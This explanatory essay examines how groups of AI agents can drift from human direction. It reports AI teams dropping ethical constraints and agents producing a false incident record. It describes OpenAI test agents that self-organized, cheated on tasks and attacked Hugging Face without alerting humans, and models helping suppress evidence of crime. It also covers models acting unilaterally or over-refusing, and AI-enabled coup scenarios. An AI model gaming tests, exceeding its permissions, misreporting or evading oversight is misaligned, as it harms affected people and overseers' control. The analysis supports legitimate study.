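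List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can accept every consistent set of opinions, give all members an equal say, treat every question alike and always produce consistent group judgments. *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus* summarizes the result. A group that has to be consistent must give up one of the other three properties, for example by letting the votes on the conditions settle the conclusion. Its judgments then cannot be inferred from what most members think about each question.

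Critics reply that members can anticipate this and vote strategically. If manager B knows that the company bases its decision on the conditions, B can save the depot by denying that it loses money. Anyone who treated the company as a single agent would conclude that it believed the depot was profitable, when one manager had lied.

Also, the puzzle shows only that a group can reach a decision its members reject. To have a goal, the company would have to consistently work toward the same outcome across its decisions.

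### Shared goals and side effects

A group of AI agents has a goal of its own if it keeps working towards a result that its members' separate goals don't include, and finds another way when the first is blocked. Much of what looks like a group's own goal is a shared goal, which each member has individually. For example, a company that uses forty copies of a scheduling agent will favour city hospitals if every copy does. Other results are side effects that nobody pursues. Drivers cause traffic jams, but they don't try to create a new jam when a wider road clears the old one.

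*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) turns this idea into a mathematical test. It counts a group as one agent if the group's actions can be predicted by assuming that it rationally pursues a goal. The paper's simplest example is a common type of learning program with two parts, a critic and an actor. The critic's only goal is to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action the critic rates highest. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but together they behave as a single agent that does.

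An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes acts rationally whatever it does, so any behaviour could pass the test if such agents counted. Calling something an agent of this kind doesn't help predict what it will do. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore distinguish these trivial agents from agents whose behaviour changes when their circumstances do.

The same idea applies to the bed company. Suppose a government began paying double for rural repairs. If the repair crews went back to the rural hospitals, the neglect had only been a side effect of pursuing revenue. If the AI managers kept finding reasons to leave the crews in the cities, the neglect would start to look like one of the company's goals.

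### Teams that lose a single agent's scruples

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), Shen, Zhu and colleagues tested whether a team of AI agents behaves as well as a single agent. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic. In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 did each of 12 tasks both alone and in a team made up entirely of copies of itself.

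Ten of the tasks were jobs for a consultancy, each based on a real case in which an American federal agency had penalized a company. The agents had roles ranging from research director to web-search intern, and they emailed one another until a communication director wrote the proposal. The single agent got the same list of roles and instructions to simulate a discussion among them. The other two tasks were to write software. One program recommended news articles and could attract more views by promoting false stories. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and could save money by missing cases.

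On average, the teams did better than single agents on the business goal and worse on ethics, which was judged by the rules Anthropic publishes for Claude's behaviour. In one task, a bank wanted more profit from its loans and mentioned that its most lucrative customers were often poorer households and certain minorities, who refinanced repeatedly and paid late fees. The single agent refused to target them and suggested programmes to improve customers' finances. The team proposed to find such customers by postcode, sell them 18-month loans with automatic offers to refinance, and prepare documents to satisfy regulators. On this task, according to Shen and colleagues' summary of the study, the single agent scored 0.1 out of 1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

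AI models graded the consultancy proposals, and cautious language can mislead such graders. Shen and colleagues therefore asked people to rate 74 proposals by what would happen if a company carried them out, without telling them whether a team had written each one. Proposals from single agents received an average ethics rating of 0.72, and those from teams received 0.38. Only one person rated each proposal, and none was recruited as an expert in ethics, but careless rating is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

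Single agents also refused the job more often, and a refusal received the top ethics score. Refusals explained about 22% of the gap in the AI graders' scores. The rest of the gap remained when Shen and colleagues compared only proposals that attempted the job.

The researchers read the agents' messages to find out why the teams did worse. It was partly because dividing a task narrowed what each agent thought about. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while an agent that had to produce a financial projection did so without raising any. A manager who split up the work tended to leave ethics out of the instructions for each part, much as a requirement can get lost when an order passes down a hierarchy.

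In one run of a news recommendation task, a single agent ranked articles lower if they were likely to be false, and 20% of its top 50 recommendations were misinformation. In a team of agents, one wrote documentation promising to minimize misinformation, while another wrote a formula that ranked the most suspect articles first. Neither had seen the other's work. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's top 50, which attracted 4.1 million simulated views, compared with 2.7 million for the single agent's. The team's ranking could have been the result of a misunderstanding rather than a choice, because the same formula would be sensible for listing articles that a moderator should check.

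The second reason was that the teams left out agents who objected. Agents who raised concerns by email often got no answer, and then their colleagues stopped writing to them. The communication director heard mainly from agents willing to help, so its proposal seldom contained a refusal, and nobody had to overrule the objectors or even disagree with them. Other agents attached a warning to an unethical plan instead of rejecting it. In the software team, an agent that had designed a balanced ranking system approved a colleague's plan to maximize misinformation without pointing out the conflict.

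The team didn't need a new goal to do this. The bank asked for profit, and the team pursued it without a constraint that the single agent had applied. If the bank's directors knew what they were asking for, this was misuse. But an owner who had tested one agent and found it scrupulous would be wrong to expect the same of a team of twelve, and that mistake could let her company drift from her direction.

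The result depends heavily on the model. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had specifically tested for safety as an agent. The table gives the single agent's ethics score minus the team's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendation | 0.14 | 0.14 |

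The gap almost closed in two settings. In the news task, the newer model's behavior improved by the same amount alone and in a team, so the gap did not change.

OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap between working alone and working in a team. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics either way, so its score had little room to fall in a team. Teams of GPT-5-mini often couldn't format their emails correctly. All these models date from 2025, and teams of newer ones may do better.

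Shen and colleagues tried 90 ways of organizing a consultancy of AI agents, with 3 to 16 agents and with or without a hierarchy, and found that these differences had small effects. The share of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered more, and adding even a few of them to a well-behaved team made its proposals worse. If a company's AI agents start dropping constraints, changing the model will therefore probably help more than reorganizing the agents.

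### A false record that nobody planned

The agents in the consultancy could see that their client wanted something dubious. Strange Loop Canon's blog essay *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a simulation with no such client. Five AI agents ran a service company called Helios Field Services, with one each for operations, finance, customers, engineering and risk. A medical customer had an outage, and its contract with Helios entitled it to a credit if the outage lasted too long.

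A decision to hold back a release had caused the problem, but the finance agent wrote a note that mentioned the release's timing and not the decision. The engineering agent worked from that note and also left out the decision, and the operations agent then updated the work order to match. By the sixth round, the company's records were consistent with each other but left out the cause. The billing system showed the outage clock as stopped, although the outage had already lasted long enough for the customer to get a credit. All five agents had received decisive evidence in the fifth round, but they wrote five more reports without changing their account.

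A single agent given the same scenario kept an accurate record. Pressure from the company's leaders had no apparent effect on the team. According to the author, the team's record became inaccurate because each agent kept to its job description and shortened the story to suit its own function, and later agents received the shortened version.

Several earlier scenarios failed to produce drift. The agents stayed cautious when the situation seemed to invite a cover-up. They resisted downgrading a serious incident when the evidence was plain, and they used the clock correctly when its correct use was obvious. They also did well when the instructions told them to read carefully and revise old explanations, or when everyone could edit one shared document.

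Strange Loop Canon changed the set-up until the failure appeared, and doesn't report how many runs went wrong. The simulation therefore shows that a team of truthful agents can produce a false record, but not how often they would. It also points to a fix that a real company could easily adopt, which is to give every agent access to the raw evidence and one shared account of an incident. The bed company's directors would have needed the same access, because an accurate record doesn't inform the board if only AI managers read it.

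### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a much larger group of AI agents organized itself without permission. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them began using a shared message board. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

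OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the agents' behavior. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that many of the agents had been set impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway. These agents attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how OpenAI graded the tests.

Within days the agents had formed something like a management hierarchy. One agent took over the notes of an earlier agent with the same task and became a coordinator. While active, it issued roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board. The agents that took on its work often passed parts of it to others, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. But other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face.

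The agents also developed rules about who owned a piece of work and who could veto a plan. When the owner of one job went silent, another agent looked for a precedent, announced a countdown and took over after nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. In another case, an agent asked the board before emailing a researcher for access to some data, and dropped the idea when a second agent vetoed the email as manipulative. The rules didn't always work. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan and then went ahead.

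Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Long-running agents recruited others that had little time left, and sometimes pressed them hard. One agent that had promised to take such a risk reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It tried to delay the experiment by two hours, but seems to have gone through with it. Many of these volunteers believed they had already ruined their own chances of success, so they were often sacrificing less than it sounds. But one still had a very large budget left and agreed only after others urged it.

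Many of the agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. A few held back, and one refused to take part. None alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered doing so. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they had to take a lot on trust. They spent six days at OpenAI, which agreed the questions with them in advance and could remove confidential information from their report. They had no access to the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. The records were too long for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, for most of the analysis. Copies of that model had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught it making mistakes and warn that it may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were.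 Their datasets did, however, cover most of the activity, including a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board.

The self-sacrifice is the best evidence that the group had a goal of its own. An agent that only wanted to pass its own test would not have ruined its own chances in order to help strangers pass theirs. Treating the board as a single agent would also have predicted some of what happened, such as hundreds of agents dropping other projects when the attack on Hugging Face began to look promising.

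But most of the behaviour can be explained more simply by an aim that the agents already had when they joined the group, unlike the reward that the actor and the critic pursue only as a pair. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the grading, 25 were following an assignment and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. The investigators had no time to check these results closely. Many agents had also started looking for ways to cheat before they found the board.

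The members may also have brought their willingness to help with them. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, although Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether this explained the agents' behaviour. The project also faltered without its leaders. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack. The remaining agents had found little of use at Hugging Face, and the attack faded before the company locked them out the next day.

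On this evidence, the incident was mostly a case of many agents with the same aim organizing themselves well enough to act as one for a few days. Keeping them apart would probably have prevented the attack, because together they did things that even a long-running agent could not have done alone. But hundreds of agents would still have been trying to cheat on their own.

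## Dissent, whistleblowing and refusal

A few of OpenAI's agents held back from the attack on Hugging Face, but none told a human about it. Leaders who depend on people have to consider that someone may refuse an order or report it.

The philosopher David Hume argued in 1741 that the governed could always overpower their rulers, so even a tyrant who drives his subjects like cattle has to keep the good opinion of his own guards. Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, built a theory of resistance on the same idea in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), arguing that a ruler's power consists of what officials, soldiers and workers do for him, and that it shrinks when they stop.

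In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organization gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Exit can weaken voice. Hirschman's example was Nigeria's state railway, which stayed bad even as it lost business to lorries, because the customers most likely to complain had left and the state covered the railway's losses.

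Employees have more options than railway customers. Suppose the managers of the hospital-bed company tell its schedulers to stop serving a rural hospital and to hide this from the directors.

| Act | A human scheduler | An AI scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Objecting | Tells her manager that the hospital needs its beds | Can do the same, if somebody reads the message |
| Leaving | Resigns, and the company has to train a replacement | Has no equivalent, because the company can start another copy |
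| Reporting outside | Calls a regulator or a journalist | Can send an email, if it has access and its training allows it |
| Refusing | Won't cancel the visits | Can decline, and its copies will probably decline too |

### How much human dissent achieves

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for about 17% of detections, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator. Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to come forward. In health care, where whistleblowers can often collect a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

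Of the whistleblowers whose names became known, 82% lost their jobs, quit under pressure or ended up with very different duties. Unsurprisingly, people keep quiet. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a 2003 study, and 85% recalled feeling unable, at least once, to raise an important problem with their boss. Dyck, Morse and Zingales later estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light.

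Refusal can matter more than these figures suggest when leaders need a particular group to act at a particular moment. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in its parliament building with a large crowd around it. The plotters planned for two KGB special forces units, Alpha and Vympel, to storm the building in the early hours of 21 August. Officers in both units concluded that an assault would kill many civilians and refused to take part. Some army generals also held back, and the coup collapsed later that day.

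Much of what is known about the refusal comes from the officers, who told their stories after the plot had failed. The plotters also hesitated. But the officers' units were the ones trained for such an assault, and nobody had a replacement ready.

A massacre is also much easier to recognize as wrong than a nine-day wait for a repair. Human dissent is therefore probably a better safeguard against atrocities than against drift, because drift may happen without anyone receiving an order worth refusing.

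### Managers who wanted the software off

People can also restrain an AI system as long as its instructions pass through them. In July 2026 Business Insider reported on internal Amazon documents and messages about software that assigns jobs to warehouse workers. According to the Swedish business site Dagens PS, Amazon tested a system that reassigned workers every three minutes, hoping to save up to 7 million working hours a year, but managers kept overriding it. newmoney's *Amazon*, a Greek account of the report, describes one manager who asked for a shutdown soon after a pilot began and promised to explain later. Within minutes, a product manager agreed to disable enforcement temporarily.

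Managers complained that the software moved workers away after brief dips in parcel numbers, and sometimes left them idle while different systems caught up with each other. In El HuffPost's *'Apágalo ahora y te lo explico'*, one manager asked whether the software understood that a tall, heavy man was much better at chasing parcels than a 67-year-old woman who weighed less than 45 kilos.

The managers were not always protecting the business. According to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自動化遇阻* (2026), Amazon's documents also describe warehouses that kept more staff than they needed and hid hours by editing time records. Amazon concluded that recommendations were not enough, and one planning document listed enforcement as the goal for 2026. The company disputes the report's central premise. It says it is testing the technology in a few American warehouses, the complaints were not widespread or persistent, and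 managers still make the final staffing decisions.

If Amazon's leaders wanted managers to follow the software, the managers who overrode it were departing from human direction. Amazon also argued, reasonably, that it couldn't measure the software's accuracy while managers ignored it. But the managers' objections showed the company what the software was getting wrong. Enforcement would stop managers from hiding hours but also make it easier to ignore those who were right.

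AI may weaken employee dissent well before it replaces employees. Novara Media's *Amazon ‘Uses AI in Warehouses to Predict Whether Workers Will Join Unions’* (2026) reports that Amazon has been accused of using a tool called Atlas to rank how likely workers are to form unions. The evidence is what appears to be a training manual for company leaders, from a court case between Amazon and the Canadian union Unifor. An employer that knows where opposition is likely could act before anyone objects.

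### Staff who never say no

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could eliminate refusal as a check on power, because a leader could replace people who might refuse with AI systems loyal only to him. Today a coup needs soldiers to cooperate, and in mature democracies they rarely do. Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so a leader wouldn't have to automate the whole army. He could also replace officials in bodies meant to restrain him, such as electoral commissions.

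Such loyalty could arise without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's examples, a military system learns to obey both the law and the head of state, but its developers never settle which comes first. In another, an AI company trains its engineering agents to follow any legal instruction, because managers think stricter ethical limits would slow the work. The agents would then build a hidden loyalty into the next model if an executive told them to, provided this was legal.

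AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* turns the second example into a full scenario. The chief executive has private access to a model that never refuses and keeps no logs. AI agents already do most of the company's research, so few people could notice what he does with it. He gets the last few access permissions he needs from submissive employees by claiming to be investigating spies. Members of the project guess that, if AI doesn't take over by itself, the chance that a chief executive will use it to become dictator is between 2% and 20%. The scenario assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they intend but can't reliably check which goals it has, and AI Futures Project admits that these two assumptions are hard to reconcile.

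A plot like this is misuse, but the lack of refusals also matters for drift. If the bed company's AI managers decide to mislead the directors, they will need other agents to write the papers, and obedient agents will write them for an AI manager as readily as for a human one.

Replacing people with copies of one AI model changes the odds that somebody will refuse an illegal order. Suppose the order needs twenty people, each with a 5% chance of refusing or telling somebody. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one will do so is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Twenty copies of one model may all decide alike, which would leave the chance at 5%. A model that reliably refused would be a stronger check than people, because a leader couldn't look for a more willing copy. But he could reword the order. If each new wording had a 3% chance of success, a hundred attempts would have about a 95% chance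 of getting at least one agreement. Unless the system kept a record, no copy would remember the earlier attempts, whereas a colonel who had refused once would remember and might warn his colleagues.

### What models do when told to break the law

*I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested 16 AI models as agents whose chief executive wanted them to suppress evidence of fraud and violent crime. Most chose to help, very often reasoning explicitly that they were covering up a crime, and only four behaved appropriately throughout.

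The leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI resisted, but it isn't clear why. The scenario was based on an earlier Anthropic experiment, so these models may have been trained on similar examples or may have recognized the test. They may also be better behaved. Testing them on a scenario unlike any published test would help to separate these explanations.

People seem to refuse more often than AI agents do. The die-rolling study that the Max Planck Society described also had human and AI agents report rolls for somebody else. When the instructions were plainly dishonest, the AI agents were far more likely than the people to carry them out. Messages forbidding this kind of cheating reduced the AI agents' compliance with dishonest instructions but usually didn't eliminate it. The models were from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

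An agent can refuse only what it recognizes as wrong. In *Agents of Chaos*, people asked AI agents they did not own to run commands, transfer data and fetch private emails. The agents complied with most requests and disclosed 124 email records. They refused only what looked openly suspicious, such as handing over their own configuration files. A dishonest manager could exploit this by dividing a crime into harmless-looking tasks. Human clerks can be fooled the same way, but they may discover the scheme by talking to each other.

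Models that refuse more often would not necessarily have better judgement. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models also refuse to help users evade rules that are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. Such a model might refuse to help an employee get round a gagging rule as readily as it would refuse to help her boss break the law.

Some models have reported wrongdoing rather than just refusing to take part in it. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic placed it in a simulated drug company whose managers had falsified a clinical trial, and gave it instructions that encouraged initiative. The model emailed American regulators to report the fraud. It was right about the fraud, but a model that misread a real company's data could seriously harm innocent people.

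### Refusing without taking control

An AI agent that never refuses will serve whoever controls it, including a thief with the right password, but one that refuses whenever it disagrees takes decisions away from the people responsible for them. If the bed company's directors considered the facts and chose to give up the rural business, and the scheduling agents kept sending crews there anyway, the company would have drifted from human direction. Many people would sympathize with the agents, but the directors would have no more control over them than they had over the pricing agents.

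Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that in high-stakes settings such as government, an AI agent should be loyal to its principal only within the law, and should refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law on its principal's behalf. Legislatures and courts set these limits, rather than the agent. According to *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), research on how to build such agents, and on why AI should obey the law at all, has become a field called legal alignment.

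The hard cases are those where the law is unclear, and they are likely to arise in a constitutional crisis. Forethought finds dangers in three ways of interpreting unclear rules. If an AI system follows what the rule's author meant, the author gains power that readers of the text can't see. If it always defers to its prediction of what a committee would decide, the committee could stage a coup. If it interprets the text on its own, it may accept a loophole that nobody anticipated. Forethought's main advice is to search for awkward cases in advance, including absurd ones, and test the AI systems on as many as possible.

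An agent that obeys the law could still neglect the rural hospitals for years, though, because neglecting unprofitable customers is legal. The proposal therefore protects much better against illegal orders than against gradual drift.

Another approach limits what an agent may do after it refuses. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude may object and decline, but it should not deceive its overseers or resist correction. Anthropic also asks Claude, for now, to basically rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, because the company doesn't think Claude's judgement is good enough.

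This seems to me the best answer to the dilemma so far. An agent that only declines leaves people free to do the job themselves, or to retrain the agent if it was wrong. But a determined leader could also switch to a model that never refuses, as the chief executive does in the AI Futures Project scenario. AI Futures Project therefore suggests that every sufficiently powerful model, including models a company uses only internally, should have to follow its published rules. Forethought also suggests splitting control of military AI among several officers, or requiring several people to approve an order, so that human refusal would still have some effect.

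Objecting to the right person probably matters more for drift than refusing does. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting steps for AI agents that find wrongdoing by the organization that made or deployed them. A report goes first to the organization's compliance staff, and then to an independent auditor or a regulator if the matter is urgent or the first step fails. The report counts as protected whistleblowing only if the agent had proper access to the information, made a serious allegation, and said nothing that reliable evidence contradicts. If it qualifies, a pseudonym conceals which agent sent it.

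The pseudonym would offer little protection because a company that disliked the reports could retrain every copy. Slavkovik and colleagues concede that companies have little incentive to build such a channel and that attackers might use it to extract secrets. They also admit that current systems mostly can't tell when their own operation is illegal, so the role is closer to auditing than to whistleblowing.

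People may not welcome such reports either. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), 20 participants (71%) judged it bad behaviour for an AI to reject its user's instructions and pass information to a superior instead, although five had mixed views, generally because the AI seemed to be acting for safety. But they were judging it mainly as its users. A director might be grateful to learn from a scheduling agent that rural hospitals were waiting nine days, even if the manager who had given the agent its orders was not.

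The bed company could adapt the ladder by letting any agent write to the directors when service to a rural hospital deteriorates, whether or not anyone has broken the law. The directors would still make every decision, but they would be better informed. Forty copies of an agent could easily send more near-identical warnings than the directors could read, so somebody would have to sort the messages first. If the AI managers did the sorting, the warnings might go unanswered, as the objectors' emails did in the AI consultancy.

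## Organizations run by code and companies without human members

An organization that replaces its managers with fixed software will do whatever its rules allow, because no manager is there to object to an instruction. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, works roughly this way. It keeps its money and rules in programs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain together. The DAOs described here had no AI managers, so they are evidence about rules and votes, not about agents that use judgement.

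A DAO that paid for hospital-bed repairs might work as follows. Investors send cryptocurrency to a program that holds the treasury, and receive tokens that each carry one vote. A token holder proposes a payment of $20,000 to a repair firm, written as an instruction the program can carry out. Token holders then have a week to vote. If enough votes are cast and most favour the payment, the program makes it, often after a delay of a day or two. The payment doesn't need a director's signature, and a bank can't block it.

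### What three DAOs did with other people's money

The best-known example was The DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain. In May 2016 it raised about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth about $150 million. Members who disagreed with the majority could leave with their share. But the fund's code paid a departing member before reducing the member's balance. An attacker wrote a program that responded to each payment by requesting another before the balance changed. A member with 100 ether could make thirty such requests and receive 3,000 ether.

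On 17 June the attacker took about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million. Five days earlier, one of The DAO's creators had assured members that a flaw of this type put none of their funds at risk. An anonymous letter, supposedly from the attacker, claimed that the money was legitimately earned because, under The DAO's own terms, the code took precedence.

The code also held the money for several weeks before anyone could withdraw it, which gave Ethereum's users time to react. On 20 July most of them adopted a new version of Ethereum's software that moved the money to where members could reclaim it. A minority thought this betrayed the idea and kept running the old version as Ethereum Classic.

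An owner who relies on a written charter to control an AI-run company should expect the charter to permit things she never intended. AI managers might do better than The DAO's code, because they could notice that a withdrawal made no sense and stop it. They might also do worse by searching for loopholes themselves, as OpenAI's agents did to pass their tests. The rescue depended on the delay and on outsiders who controlled the system The DAO ran on. A company that can spend its money at once through ordinary banks might have neither protection.

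Beanstalk, a DAO that issued a digital currency meant to be worth one dollar, lost its money through a vote. Members had votes in proportion to their deposits, and an emergency rule let two-thirds of the votes pass a proposal after one day. On 16 April 2022 an attacker proposed transferring the deposits to himself. The next day he borrowed about $1 billion in flash loans, which need no security because the borrower takes and repays them within a single transaction. He deposited the money, passed his proposal, emptied the treasury and repaid the loans within seconds. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, and the attacker kept nearly $80 million.

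This was theft rather than drift, but an AI-run company that obeys whoever holds the votes would have the same weakness. A sensible manager would have asked why a stranger with a day-old proposal suddenly controlled the organization. A simpler precaution is to count only votes that people held before the proposal appeared, much as ordinary companies set a date that determines which shareholders may vote.

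Compound, a DAO that runs a lending service, shows how few people may be needed to win a vote. In July 2024 a group led by a trader known as Humpy asked for 499,000 of Compound's tokens, worth about $24 million, to put into an investment scheme it ran. Two earlier versions of the proposal had failed, but the third passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636. Holders of 6.8% of the 10 million tokens Compound had issued approved the proposal, while nearly 87% of the tokens were not used to vote. After an outcry, Humpy agreed within days to drop the plan in exchange for work on a scheme to reward token holders.

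Compound's members still had all their original legal rights, but most of them weren't paying attention. Votes are also concentrated in other DAOs. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis reported in 2022 that in ten major DAOs, fewer than 1% of token holders had 90% of the voting power. AI managers could take advantage of inattentive owners more easily than Humpy did, because they would write the proposals and wouldn't need to buy any votes. But Compound's members could at least read the proposal and see who would benefit, which the bed company's directors could not do.

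### How to leave a company to a program

A DAO has members, even if they rarely vote. Shawn Bayern, a law professor, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that American law already permits a company with no members. Cryptocurrency lets a program hold money without a bank account. A program that runs vending machines could take payment in bitcoin and use it to pay people to refill the machines. But it would need a legal person to act through to own property or sue a supplier.

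Bayern's candidate is the limited liability company, or LLC, an American type of business whose owners are called members and set most of its rules in a private operating agreement. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) gives four steps:

1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
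3. She transfers the program and any equipment it needs to the company.
4. She resigns, which leaves the company without members.

The last step, leaving the company without members, is the controversial one. Under a model statute that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. But the statute also lists the rules that an operating agreement can't change, and the 90-day rule isn't on the list. So the founder can write an agreement that lets the company continue indefinitely without members. Only one state would need to allow this, because American courts apply the law of the state where a company is registered to its internal affairs.

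Bayern also proposes alternatives in case a court insists on members. The founder could set up two LLCs, make each the sole member of the other, and resign from both. Or she could pay 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members under an agreement that requires 990 of them to approve any change. To ensure that no change passes, she could pay twenty of them to promise to vote against every proposal.

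Bayern (2019) asks on a University of Oxford law blog whether a company with no members differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously. Those members' authority would be nominal by design, whereas that of the bed company's directors became nominal gradually. Humans would have almost no more control over such a company than over one with no members, so a law requiring every company to have a human member would achieve very little by itself.

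A company without members would still have to obey the law. Customers could sue it, regulators could fine it and the state could dissolve it. If nobody had programmed it to hire a lawyer, it would lose lawsuits by default. Its designer might also be liable, because an LLC doesn't protect people from the consequences of their own negligence.

### Would courts or states prevent it?

Bayern's main critic is Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*. According to Bayern, Scherer objects that statutes describe an LLC as an organization of one or more persons, so a company that loses its last member is no longer an LLC. He also thinks courts would reject a company run only by software as an absurd result that no legislature intended.

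Bayern replies that a definition doesn't override a statute's operative provisions. New York's law defines an LLC as Scherer describes, but also lets one survive without members in some cases. Virginia lets an LLC begin with no members and sets no default time limit for finding one. Bayern also questions what a court would gain by intervening. Suppose a robot's company buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours sue when the house is worth $390,000. A judge who dissolved the company would have to decide who gets the house, although it isn't clear that anybody has been wronged. The company would also continue to exist while it settled its affairs, which can take years.

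Bayern makes a good case that the wording of the statutes permits such a company. His prediction about judges is less convincing. Legislators allowed memberless companies for modest purposes, such as letting lawyers prepare a company before it has an owner. A judge could reasonably treat a permanent one as an abuse of that permission, especially if it had injured someone. No court appears to have ruled on the question. A registry is even less likely to stop such a company, because the founder files little more than a name, an address and an agent to receive legal papers, and the operating agreement stays private.

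Bayern accepts that legislatures could close the gap. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, doubts that they would. A company can register in one state, do business in all the others and remain under the first state's company law. States earn fees from registration, so they compete to offer rules that founders like. A state that banned companies run by algorithms would lose fees, and founders who wanted one would register it elsewhere. LoPucki therefore expects the competition to leave hardly any restrictions. This alarms him because he thinks algorithms would have their greatest advantage over human managers in crime, since nobody can imprison them.

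Governments would also struggle to find these companies. LoPucki describes a test in which the political scientist J.C. Sharman and colleagues sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 company-formation firms in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms didn't ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. In an earlier test, Sharman formed a Nevada corporation whose papers didn't mention him, and one of the five largest American banks opened an account for it after seeing a scan of his driving licence, which showed an old address.

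LoPucki thought Congress was unlikely to make companies disclose their real owners. Congress did so in 2021, but *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) notes that the Treasury now exempts companies created in the United States.

### What the statutes allow

States have competed for DAOs much as LoPucki would have predicted. Vermont passed a law for blockchain-based companies in 2018, and Wyoming passed one specifically for DAOs in 2021. Tennessee, Utah and New Hampshire passed their own over the next three years. Wyoming's law originally let a DAO describe itself as "algorithmically managed", as long as somebody could update its code. It also dissolved any DAO that approved no proposals and took no action for a year. A second Wyoming law, passed in 2024 for nonprofit DAOs, requires at least 100 members. These statutes let code manage an organization, but they are still written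 for organizations with members.

Legislators have been much less willing to grant AI legal personhood. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying it to AI, and generally also to animals and features of the natural environment. Utah had passed its DAO law only a year earlier. These laws are some evidence against LoPucki's argument, although a state loses no registration fees by denying personhood to an AI system.

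None of the three laws clearly blocks Bayern's route, because the legal person in his scheme is the company, not the program that controls it. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 comes closer. It would declare AI systems non-sentient, deny them personhood, and bar them from owning property or managing a company. The ban on managing a company would make Bayern's second step illegal, though it could be enforced only if someone discovered the violation.

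Claims that an AI owns or controls a company need checking against the legal documents. American CryptoFed, which became the first DAO registered under Wyoming's law in July 2021, had a former mayor of Cheyenne as its chief executive. Skyfall AI owns the businesses that its system Steve runs. Public registers often don't show who owns a company, because states such as Delaware and Wyoming let an LLC register without naming its owners. The operating agreement would be better evidence. Because owners can go unnamed, a few memberless companies could already exist without outsiders knowing.

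### A company that AI runs and people own

Arbel and colleagues want AI agents to work through companies whose human owners anyone can identify. They worry that after an accident, nobody will be able to tell which agent caused it or whom it was working for. In their example, a man lets Claude improve his home internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his network has been using a defence contractor's without permission. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and the rest deny responsibility.

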